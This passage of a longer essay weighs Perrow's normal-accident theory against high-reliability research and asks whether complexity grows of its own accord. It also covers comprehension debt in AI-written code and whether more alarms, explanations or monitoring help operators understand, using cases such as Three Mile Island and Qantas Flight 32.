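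Soon after Perrow's book appeared, a group at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to do what he thought impossible. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The group also studied air traffic control and an electricity grid.

Rochlin and colleagues agreed that nobody could know every task on a carrier, or the order in which the crew must do them. Much of the knowledge was not written down. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, yet the ships kept working well. Long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship, and nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. The researchers thought the turnover helped, because newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparatory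 training by two weeks, the risks to its crew and equipment were visibly higher.

The carriers also suggested an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central control. The ship was formally a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who saw a danger had a duty to stop everything. Superiors did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. An organisation can apparently be centralised for some purposes and decentralised for others, and switch between the two as circumstances change.

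Perrow answered briefly in *Accidents, Normal*, relying on Scott Sagan, a political scientist who had examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Sagan compared them with both theories and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Training was ineffective, the military often failed to learn from accidents, and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. Perrow argued that better separation rules and narrower air lanes had loosened the coupling in air traffic control, so its success supported his advice.

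Dulac and colleagues extend this reply to the carriers. The Berkeley group observed them in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert aircraft, which gave the operation slack. Dulac and colleagues also quote two high-reliability researchers as writing that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". This and the statement that nobody could know every task can both be true if the crew collectively holds knowledge that no single member has. The carriers are good evidence that a group can do this when its technology changes slowly and its members train together constantly, but weaker evidence about a company that changes its software every day.

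Each side's choice of cases also favoured its own conclusion. The Berkeley group looked for organisations with good records, while Sagan examined past mishaps. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Karlene Roberts later acknowledged that the units the group first studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to.

### Can anyone test whether accidents are inevitable?

Perrow wrote that "normal" described a property of the system, not the frequency of accidents: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In this sense, the claim that accidents are normal is nearly impossible to refute, because any risk above zero eventually produces one. If each of 400 plants has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 98 per cent. With a one in a million chance per plant, it is 4 per cent. Accidents are inevitable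 in the long run in both cases, but only the higher risk gives much reason to close the plants. The same reasoning applies to dams, which Perrow classed as linear rather than complex.

A useful test has to compare rates. Perrow accepted this in practice when he welcomed a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. In 2001 he also forecast that the growth of air travel would guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, most of them preventable. At the recent rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, large jets would have to make about 130 million flights a year to have one a month, several times the actual number. Oliver and colleagues thought the plateau that Amalberti had observed appeared to support Perrow, but the airlines' accident rate later fell well below it. Perrow counted aircraft among the complex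 and tightly coupled systems, so the airlines' record is evidence against the practical version of his claim.

Aviation may have become more linear or more loosely coupled, as a defender of the theory could argue. But if a good safety record is enough to move a system to a safer part of the grid, no record can count against the theory. High-reliability research has a similar problem. Roberts once proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would qualify, since one can imagine it failing at every second of the day.

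To avoid this, engineers who have not seen the accident records could score many plants for complexity and coupling. Others would then count the accidents in which several small failures interacted unexpectedly. If complex, tightly coupled plants had no more of these accidents per year of operation than linear plants with similar hazards, Perrow would be wrong about what causes them. If the rate at the complex, tightly coupled plants kept falling as their owners added safeguards, he would be wrong about the remedy.

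Near misses would have to count too, because disasters are too rare. The American government calculated that 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal, which killed thousands. None became a comparable disaster, because other conditions, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood, were missing. Perrow's theory also leaves out several of the worst disasters of its time. He judged that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

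Woods' rule is easier to check because chaos engineering already produces the data. Each exercise begins with a written prediction, so a company can count how often its engineers are wrong. If they were wrong no more often about large systems than about small ones, that would cast serious doubt on the rule.

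## Does complexity grow of its own accord?

Perrow and Woods begin with systems that are already complex. Parameswaran's loop also needs complexity to grow from within, as engineers add controls to deal with the side effects of earlier controls. Derivatives trading and the Spanish grid are weak examples of this, since much of their new complexity came from outside the controls. Operators can fall behind in either case, but a company could choose to stop adding complexity that it creates itself, whereas it may need more controls to keep up with changes in its surroundings.

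### How one fix leads to another

Suppose a pump keeps rainwater out of a road underpass. The water collects in a pit that overflows at 3 metres. The pump starts when the water reaches 2 metres and stops when it has fallen to 1.5. Over several years, engineers change the software:

1. Waves in the pit sometimes start the pump for no reason. The engineers add a rule that the water must stay above 2 metres for three minutes before the pump starts.
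2. Frequent starts overheat the motor, so they add a second rule that the pump must rest for ten minutes after each stop.
3. In a cloudburst, the water rises by 12 centimetres a minute. The pump stops at 1.5 metres and rests while the water climbs to 2.7. Only then does the software start timing the three minutes, and the pit overflows before they are up.
4. The engineers add a third rule, which cancels both delays at 2.8 metres. They give it a separate sensor, which somebody has to test.

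Either delay alone would have been safe. The pump would have started at about 2.4 metres with only the first delay and at 2.7 metres with only the second. An attendant who finds 2.5 metres of water and a silent pump now has to know all the rules to tell whether anything is wrong.

Waves and a hot motor prompted the first two rules, and the engineers would have had to deal with both problems somehow. Only the third rule exists because of other rules, so only that part of the complexity clearly came from within the system. A variable-speed pump, which can run slowly without stopping, might have made all three rules unnecessary.

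### What Beniger wrote about controlling control

Parameswaran credited Beniger with observing that, after a certain point, further rounds of control aim at "controlling the control process itself". Beniger did write something close to this. Spinuzzi (2006), in *Reading :: The Control Revolution*, a review with page references, reports that Beniger expected information technologies to be applied at higher and higher levels of control. On Macroresilience, Parameswaran went further with his own argument that, beyond a threshold, complexity, fragility and poor performance feed one another.

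In his opening chapter, Beniger mostly describes new controls as a response to the larger flow of goods that earlier controls made possible, rather than to the complexity of those earlier controls. In the passages quoted on Whiki's *Beniger 1986*, better control of factories produced a flood of goods, which required better control of distribution, and mass printing and mailing let companies reach consumers across the country.

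Beniger's figures don't separate the two causes either. According to Spinuzzi, the information sector grew from 0.2 per cent of the American civilian workforce in 1800 to 46.6 per cent in 1980. The total includes both people who processed information about goods and customers and people who checked other clerks' work. Beniger was more hopeful than Parameswaran about skill. He thought technologies that appear to deskill people also teach them new skills and more complex tasks.

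### Whittle's jet engine

*Why Do Things Become More Complex?*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1993), gives a clearer example of controls that need their own controls. Frank Whittle's original jet engine of the 1930s had a few hundred parts, only one of which moved, a compressor joined to a turbine. Its modern successors are 30 to 50 times more powerful and have more than 22,000 parts.

Arthur calls the process behind this "structural deepening". Engineers push a technology until some part reaches a limit, and then add a subsystem to work around the limit. The subsystem has limits too, so they add further subsystems to that. Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, follows one such chain through the compressor:

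- Engineers replaced two or three compressors with a larger assembly, to raise the air pressure.
- The assembly had to work at different heights and speeds, so they added movable vanes to regulate the incoming air.
- The vanes needed a control unit to sense the conditions and adjust them.
- The compressed air could now surge backwards through the engine, so they added valves to release it.
- Those valves needed sensors and a control unit as well.

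Measuring instruments can grow more complex in the same way. Astronomers look for planets around other stars by detecting tiny shifts in the colour of starlight. They pass the light through a chamber of iodine vapour to get a fixed reference. The chamber's temperature can drift, so they need another system to keep it stable. This and other corrections improved the method from detecting stellar movements of about 50 metres per second in 1990 to about 1 metre per second.

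Arthur mostly admires this kind of complexity, because competition between engine makers removes parts that do nothing useful. He worries more about organisations where nothing removes such parts. A university that once needed a few people to manage its research grants now has a development department, a legal department, a grants accounting office and several others, whose staff have careers to protect. Parameswaran's banks and regulators may be more like the university than the engine maker.

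The number of parts is also a poor measure of how well operators can understand a system, since a pilot needs to know about the bleed valves only if their failure calls for a decision in flight.

Arthur differs from Parameswaran most over whether the growth can be reversed. *On the Evolution of Complexity* (Arthur, 1993) describes growth by added subsystems as intermittent and reversible. Whittle's simple jet engine, for example, replaced piston engines that had become extremely complicated. But the first jet engines went into new aircraft while the older aircraft kept flying. A bank or a power grid usually has to replace its controls while they are in use, and the new design has to do everything that customers have come to rely on.

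### Lehman's laws

Software is the best place to look for a general tendency towards complexity, because programmers keep old versions that researchers can measure. In the 1970s the computer scientists László Belady and Meir Lehman proposed several laws of how large programs change. One, in *A model of large program development*, holds that a system's entropy (its lack of structure) increases with time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". Later versions of the law replaced "entropy" with "complexity".

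Belady and Lehman gave both external and internal causes. Users want new functions, and programmers constantly have to repair faults, some of which come from their own earlier work. Under their first law, in the 1974 wording that *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) reproduces, a program keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to replace or restructure it.

The condition about maintenance makes the law of increasing complexity hard to refute. If a program becomes more complex, the law is right, and if it becomes simpler, somebody must have done the necessary work. Researchers can still ask how often complexity grows in practice, and their answers are mixed:

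- Early tests largely supported the laws, according to *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis*. But most of them used closed-source software, which outsiders cannot inspect, and many covered only one system or a few.
- For open-source software, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) cites several studies in which three of the laws held for most projects but not all.
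- *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) looked at collections of reusable programs that depend on one another. It found partial support for increasing complexity, using the number of dependencies per package as the measure.
- The Mozilla web browser went the other way. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes how a redesign reduced the coupling between its parts, which then stayed low as the browser grew. The same review cites a study of 108 fairly small open-source projects in which size and structural complexity could follow different courses.
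- *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) tested a related law, that programs grow smoothly. In some open-source projects, entropy doubled within 50 sets of changes and then fell by 10 to 50 per cent.

So complexity often grows, but programmers can reduce it, sometimes quickly. These studies measured the code, and they don't show whether the programmers understood it less well. They also used different measures of complexity, and a program can improve on one while getting worse on another. For example, a browser with few connections between its parts may still contain some very complicated parts.

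Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on Lehman's "unless". Suppose a control system consists of rules. Each year outside demands add *e* rules, every existing rule leads engineers to add *f* more on average, and the engineers manage to remove *r*. The change over a year in a system with *C* rules is

e + fC − r

Suppose *e* is 20, *f* is 0.05 and *r* is 100. The result depends on the size of the system:

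| Existing rules | New rules from outside demands | New rules because of existing ones | Rules removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 100 | −30 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 100 | +20 |

The engineers can simplify the system faster than it grows until it reaches 1,600 rules, after which it grows faster every year. This is one way to define the threshold that Parameswaran never located. It lies at (r − e)/f, so the company can raise it by spending more on simplification. A redesign can also bring the system back below the threshold, as may have happened with Mozilla. The numbers here are invented, and a real company would find *f* the hardest to estimate.

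### How much complexity the surroundings demand

W. Ross Ashby explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) why some growth in complexity comes from outside. His law of requisite variety limits what a controller with few possible responses can achieve.

Suppose rain adds a whole number of centimetres of water, from 1 to 8, to a pit every hour, which makes eight possible disturbances. The pump has two settings, off and on, and removes 4 centimetres an hour when it is on. The best plan is to leave it off for the four lightest rains and switch it on for the four heaviest. The water then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 centimetres an hour, depending on the rain.

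No plan for running the pump can reduce the number of different results below four. The eight amounts of rain give eight different results when the pump is off, and eight different results when it is on. Each result can therefore come from at most two amounts of rain, one for each setting, so there must be at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 results. To make the water rise by the same amount every hour, the pump would need eight settings, removing from 0 to 7 centimetres. As a controller's surroundings become more varied, it needs more responses, or its results will become more varied too.

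A growing control system is therefore not by itself evidence that efforts at control have backfired. After the switch to solar and wind power, Spain's grid operators would have needed more ways to manage voltage even if every earlier control had worked perfectly.

But Ashby's law concerns the number of responses, and a dial with eight settings can be easy to understand. *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution* (Heylighen, 1996) analyses complexity as a combination of variety and dependency. The eight settings add variety. The rules in the underpass example also depended on one another, because one timer could not start until another had finished, which made the pump hard to predict.

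The law also assumes that different disturbances lead to different results under the same response. Engineers can sometimes design a system so that the results are the same. A pit ten times as wide would absorb the difference between a light and a heavy rain without any decisions. This is Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling, and it leaves the operator with less to learn.

### Modules and hidden connections

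Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave the best-known reason for thinking that complexity can stay manageable. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One assembles each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable groups of about ten parts and then joins the groups, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. Simon argued that complex systems made of stable subsystems will evolve much faster than others of the same size. He also thought they were easier to understand, because most interactions take place within a subsystem.

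Dividing a hundred parts into ten modules of ten can reduce the number of possible interactions from 4,950 to 495, if any two modules can affect each other only through one agreed connection. Each module has 45 internal pairs, which makes 450 in all, and there are 45 connections between modules. An engineer who looks after one module has to understand its 45 internal pairs and its nine connections to other modules, a total of 54.

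This works only if the modules have no other connections. The system has 4,500 pairs of parts in different modules. If the parts in 1 per cent of these pairs affect each other through a shared clock, power supply or log file, the system has 45 hidden connections, as many as the official ones. An engineer who suspects a hidden connection but does not know where it is may have to consider all 4,500 pairs. The blocked log collector in the SNAFUcatchers workshop was a hidden connection of this kind.

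Modules therefore reduce *f*, the rate at which existing rules give rise to new ones, for as long as engineers keep the boundaries intact. A programmer in a hurry can usually fix a fault faster by reaching into another module than by changing the agreed connection. Each shortcut takes little effort, and the extra work falls mostly on whoever has to change that module later. Mozilla's low coupling after its redesign suggests that a team can maintain the boundaries for years, though Mozilla is only one project.

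### AI-written code

AI-written code is a good test of whether systems outgrow the people who look after them. When programmers wrote code themselves, they had to think about most lines at least once. Now AI systems can write it much faster than people can, and programmers can add a thousand lines without reading them.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software engineering, reported that coding agents produced code faster than developers could understand it, and that the code was hard to follow. Teams knew this and often put off understanding the code as long as it worked. Many then had the AI maintain the code. One participant described having the AI analyse and fix a bug, then running regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. The study put the effectiveness of this approach at 53.9 per cent and warned that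 it made teams more dependent on AI without improving their understanding.

This closely resembles Parameswaran's fifth and sixth steps. An automatic system creates a problem of understanding, and the team responds by using more of the same system. But these are developers' descriptions of their work, and the study did not compare the amount of new code with the hours available to review it. The tests are also a control that people can read, at least as long as people write them.

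Researchers use the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) looked for this debt in 621 diaries by 207 students. Students accumulated it most directly by accepting AI-written code without knowing why it worked, which caused trouble later when somebody had to modify it. Some students found that they still needed some understanding, because they had to work out where to insert the code and whether its names and data types matched the rest. An agent that edits the whole program can do this work too, which removes one of the remaining reasons to read the code.

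How much someone uses AI is a poor measure of the debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that a student who delegates a lot can still understand the result by testing and explaining it, while a single opaque component in a critical place can do a lot of harm.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured understanding more directly. The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers short programming tasks in Java. Each participant wrote one solution unaided and another with an AI chat program. The researchers then planted errors in both solutions and asked the participant to find them. They did not mention the search beforehand, so that nobody would study the code more carefully than usual.

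Participants wrote code significantly faster with AI. But they found 11 per cent more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in generated code, and finished checking it 20 per cent faster. Those who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. About a third of participants said they understood their own code better than the generated code.

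These differences are modest, and the setting probably makes them smaller than they would be at work. Each solution was a single short method, and participants searched it during the same session. The chat program used a fairly small model that often needed correction, so people had a reason to read its code. The gap may be wider with a coding agent. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 participants that found no major difference between working with AI and without it. Another study found that people who frequently checked the AI's work understood the program better.

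None of these experiments followed a program long enough to see whether its complexity led to more complexity, but they do suggest one way it could. Engineers are reluctant to delete a rule they don't understand, because they can't tell what depends on it. In the earlier example, suppose the system has 1,000 rules and is shrinking by 30 a year. If poor understanding cuts the number of rules engineers dare to remove each year from 100 to 50, the system starts to grow by 20 a year instead, and the threshold falls from 1,600 rules to 600.

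AI could also raise the threshold. If a reliable program could find redundant rules and prove that removing them was safe, the same engineers might remove 200 a year, and the threshold would rise to 3,600. Much may depend on how managers reward the work, because a deleted rule usually goes unnoticed, while a new function is easy to show to a customer.

### The records that would settle it

Version histories show when programmers changed a system but rarely give a reliable reason for each change. A company could ask its engineers to label every change to a control system as a response to an outside demand, a repair to an earlier change, or a control for managing other controls. Reviewers who did not know the purpose of the study could check a sample of the labels. After ten or twenty years, the company would know what share of the system's complexity was endogenous, meaning that it came from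 repairs and added controls rather than outside demands, and whether that share was rising.

It would have to measure understanding separately. Companies have sometimes used records of who wrote a piece of code to estimate who knows it, but *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI code generation invalidates such measures. A direct test would be better. Every few months, engineers and operators could predict what the system would do in ten randomly chosen situations, then check their predictions in a simulation. The situations should include some in which several rules apply at once.

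If Parameswaran is right, the endogenous share will rise and people's predictions will get worse, even if the surroundings barely change. If outside demands are the main cause, complexity should level off when those demands do. If Arthur is right about cycles, the records should show long periods of growth broken by redesigns, and people's predictions should improve after each redesign. A metro line that has kept the same track, trains and timetable for twenty years would be a good first case to study, because its engineers would have few outside reasons to make the signalling software more complex.

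## Does more information help operators understand?

When operators lose track of a system, managers tend to add alarms after incidents, put up more dashboards, have the software explain its advice, or monitor staff more closely. Parameswaran expected these measures to make matters worse, while most human-factors researchers expect well-designed ones to help.

Extra information can make operators' understanding worse in at least three ways. With overload, the operator can't find the important reading among the others in time. With false confidence, people believe a display shows something it doesn't measure, so they stop checking. With adaptation, people who know they are being watched change what they do, which makes the record less accurate. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

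### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the turbine and then the reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off excess pressure, as it should have, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The control room had a light for this valve, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that it showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other instruments that indicated a leak. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, and feared that the system was filling up completely. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.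 The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A year before the accident, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company did nothing.

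The alarms overloaded the operators, and the valve light gave them false confidence. Silencing ninety of the alarms would have left the light just as misleading. The operators also had too little information, because no instrument directly showed the valve's position. Goedicke and colleagues propose a switch that moves by itself to show a machine's state. Such a switch would have helped only if a sensor on the valve had controlled it. If the command to close had controlled it, the switch would have been wrong too, and probably more convincing than a light.

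The reactor's manufacturer had installed a data recorder at the plant for the start-up period and never removed it. It preserved a large amount of information that helped investigators analyse the accident. With months to study these records, they could understand that morning far better than the people in the control room had.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The control system had shown a valve as open when it was shut, the reverse of the mistake at Three Mile Island. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every two or three seconds.

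HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists too many alarms as one reason the operators responded less effectively. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. An overview might have helped more than fewer alarms. A display like the one Vicente tested, which compares the flow into a vessel with the flow out, could have revealed the blockage even though the valve's indicator was wrong.

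Five years later EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, published guidelines on alarm rates. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable. In the first ten minutes after a plant upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms, but more than a hundred is definitely excessive. These are rules of thumb, since an alarm with a clear instruction takes less time to handle than one the operator has to diagnose. But the rate at Milford Haven was about 250 in ten minutes, which would be unmanageable even if the limits were reasonably adjusted for the type of alarm.

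Alarm floods usually contain much less information than the number of alarms suggests. When a pump stops, flow and pressure fall, a tank runs low and equipment downstream gets hot, and each of these changes can set off its own alarm. If the same thirty alarms always follow the same fault, together they give the operator no more information than one of them would, but the operator has to read all thirty to find that out.

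Software also removed a physical limit on the number of alarms. On older panels, every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, so an engineer had to decide whether it was worth the space. A programmer can add an alarm with little effort, but whoever deletes it later is responsible if the fault it was meant to catch occurs. This is a better example of Parameswaran's endogenous complexity than most of his own examples, because many alarms exist only because of an earlier incident.

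Removing unnecessary alarms can help. Boston Medical Center changed the heart monitors on one ward so that they stopped sounding for conditions that needed no action, and let nurses adjust the alarm limits for individual patients. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, with no reported harm to patients. This before-and-after comparison on a single ward was too small to detect a rare death from a missed alarm, but it suggests that most of the audible alarms had not been helping anyone.

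### Fifty minutes over Singapore

Some crews cope with a flood of information. On 4 November 2010, about four minutes after Qantas Flight 32 took off from Singapore for Sydney, a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's four engines. One fragment tore through the left wing and cut wiring for several systems. Another cut a second bundle of wires, which included the backup for some of those systems.

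The cockpit display first showed an overheating turbine. A "multitude" of other messages soon followed, according to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013). Macroresilience quotes a press account of 54 warnings and error messages, with nearly 60 checklists to work through. The co-pilot later said that at one point he kept his thumb over the button that muted the alarms.

According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s "professional" response*, the crew then considered returning at once or climbing, but decided to circle at the same altitude while they dealt with the messages. This took 50 minutes, and the autopilot stayed on throughout. If there really were almost 60 checklists, they spent an average of less than a minute on each. Afterwards, they tested how the damaged aircraft handled and landed it safely.

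Parameswaran used this flight as an example of operators deluged with information, but several things helped the crew cope. Two check captains were on board for a training exercise, so five pilots shared the work. The aircraft could stay in the air while they read the messages. Each message led to a procedure, so they could make progress before they had worked out everything that was wrong. The handling checks then gave them direct evidence about whether they could land, which messages about individual systems could not have provided. With the usual crew and a spreading fire, the same list of messages might have been much more dangerous.

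### When most alarms are false

Most of the messages on Flight 32 resulted from real damage. In ordinary operation, false alarms are a more common problem, and they can outnumber genuine alarms even when the detector is very accurate.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A million checks would give these results on average:

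| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are genuine, or about 1 in 100. The detector is rarely wrong on any one check, but so few checks involve a real fault that false alarms far outnumber genuine ones.

Such an alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of a fault about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, but checking every alarm can take up most of the operator's time. Suppose a plant has 1,000 of these detectors, each making one check an hour. In ten hours they make 10,000 checks, with one real fault and about 100 false alarms. If the operator spends five minutes on each alarm, the alarms take up more than eight of the ten hours. An operator who starts to dismiss them will be right 99 times out of 100, but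 will probably dismiss the real one too.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught every fault, only about 1 in 100 alarms would be genuine. Reducing false alarms from 1 per cent of healthy checks to 0.01 per cent would make about half of the alarms genuine. One way to do this is to sound the alarm only when two detectors agree. The pair would miss about 2 per cent of faults instead of 1 per cent, which may be an acceptable trade-off. As with spare safety channels, this works only if the two detectors err independently.

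By the same arithmetic, alarms become less believable as a plant gets safer. If better maintenance makes the fault ten times rarer and nobody changes the detector, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is genuine. Adding detectors for ever rarer faults also lowers the share of genuine alarms. This effect occurs even if operators lose no skill or attention, and it gives some support to Parasuraman's view that people find errors harder to catch in nearly perfect systems.

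### Showing people how a model works

Alarms draw attention to a problem but give little information about it. Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether to trust a computer's advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York using a simple statistical model. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight features. Half of each group saw the model's workings, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other half had a "black box" that showed only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same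 rounded prediction, so that only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so in one sense they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-feature black box. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to copy it.

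The last two apartments were odd. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people with the black box did. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, and between 0.3 and 0.4 in two of the later ones. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the black box would make the larger correction about 55 to 60 per cent of the time. The effect is fairly small, but people who expect transparency to expose errors would predict the opposite.

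The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American median and found the same thing. In the third, however, participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model, and those who then saw its workings were no worse than the others at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who had first looked at an apartment by themselves were more likely to notice that it was odd. They also considered anchoring, in which a number somebody has just seen or written down pulls their next estimate towards it. In the earlier experiments, people who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price as their guess of its prediction.

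The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and transparency still did harm, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and among them the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw its workings and those who did not.

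Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. This is plausible for the transparent eight-feature model, which produced the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. It is less plausible for the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model and added very few numbers to the screen. The display may instead have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area, the two features the model used, and away from bedrooms, which it didn't use. The warning would work under either explanation. There is less evidence that false confidence caused the harm. People reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second.

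The participants were members of the public who were paid between $1 and $2.50 for a short task. An experienced estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms whatever was on the screen, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be among staff at a refinery or an airline. Transparency also helped the researchers, who were experts. They designed the odd apartments by reading the model's workings and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms, which would have been much harder with a black box. Information that distracts a person deciding one case after another may help someone who has time to look for a model's weaknesses.

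Trained operators can also stop checking a computer's recommendations when they are busy. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews several decades of research on automation alongside newer studies of AI tools. In one experiment it cites, people running a simulated spacecraft followed the computer's recommendations without properly assessing them, so they missed failures. In another, air traffic controllers with an unreliable warning aid were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft than controllers without one. Recovering from a missed error adds work, which leaves less time to check the next recommendation. Overloaded operators can therefore trust a computer too much, even when they know it makes mistakes.

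### The curtain in the factory

Unlike a valve, a worker may act differently when watched. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a plant in southern China that was then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Its managers had made almost everything visible. They could see across production floors as long as several football fields, hat colours showed each worker's job and rank, and whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output.

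Three students who had grown up in China took jobs on the lines for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Their fellow workers taught them quicker or easier methods, and told them to switch to the official method whenever a manager came near. The official way of attaching barcoded covers to circuit boards took two hands and several extra movements. One student estimated that the workers' own way was at least four times as fast. Lines also used more people than the rules allowed, and sent the extra ones to a rest area when important visitors arrived. One whiteboard showed the line meeting its target of 240 exactly every hour, because the man who filled it in wrote down that number without checking the real count.

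The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid their methods because managers might reprimand them for departing from the posted procedure, and because fixing a problem quietly was easier than giving an explanation, which took time and required data they did not have. The coloured hats were meant to help workers find the right expert, but they also helped workers see managers coming.

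Bernstein returned to run an experiment that would have made the lines even more visible. Then a worker remarked that they could be much more productive behind curtains, and Bernstein decided to test that idea instead. Curtains went up around two randomly chosen lines, out of about sixteen that made nearly identical products, and stayed up for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift. The average output, in units without defects per hour, was:

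| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output rose by 24.0 units an hour on the curtained lines and fell by 0.9 on the others. The difference, 24.9 units, is about 11.5 per cent of the curtained lines' earlier output. Bernstein's estimates that adjust for differences between lines are smaller, about 7 or 8 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only two pairs of curtains.

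People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in an experiment. The night shift is a check on this, because its workers thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. Night output on the curtained lines still rose, from 212 to 247 units an hour.

Behind the curtains, workers swapped stations to clear bottlenecks and learned one another's jobs. The students listed 16 new ideas that the workers tried in the first week. On one line, workers copied down error messages they couldn't read in English and had an engineer translate them, so they could fix simple faults without waiting for help. Fewer people wandered over to chat or play with the parts. The workers thought that quick adjustments, experiments and fewer interruptions had contributed about equally to the gain. Perhaps a third of it therefore came from fewer interruptions, which have little to do with whether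 managers were getting accurate information.

The curtains hid the workers' movements, but managers still received output and quality data electronically and could walk in whenever they liked. The workers became more open with one another. They moved the whiteboard, with its smoothed figures, outside the curtain and put the real count on screens inside, where the whole team could see it. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and many people went in to find out what was different. Managers may well have learned more about good methods this way than by watching the whole floor, although Bernstein measured production, not what managers understood.

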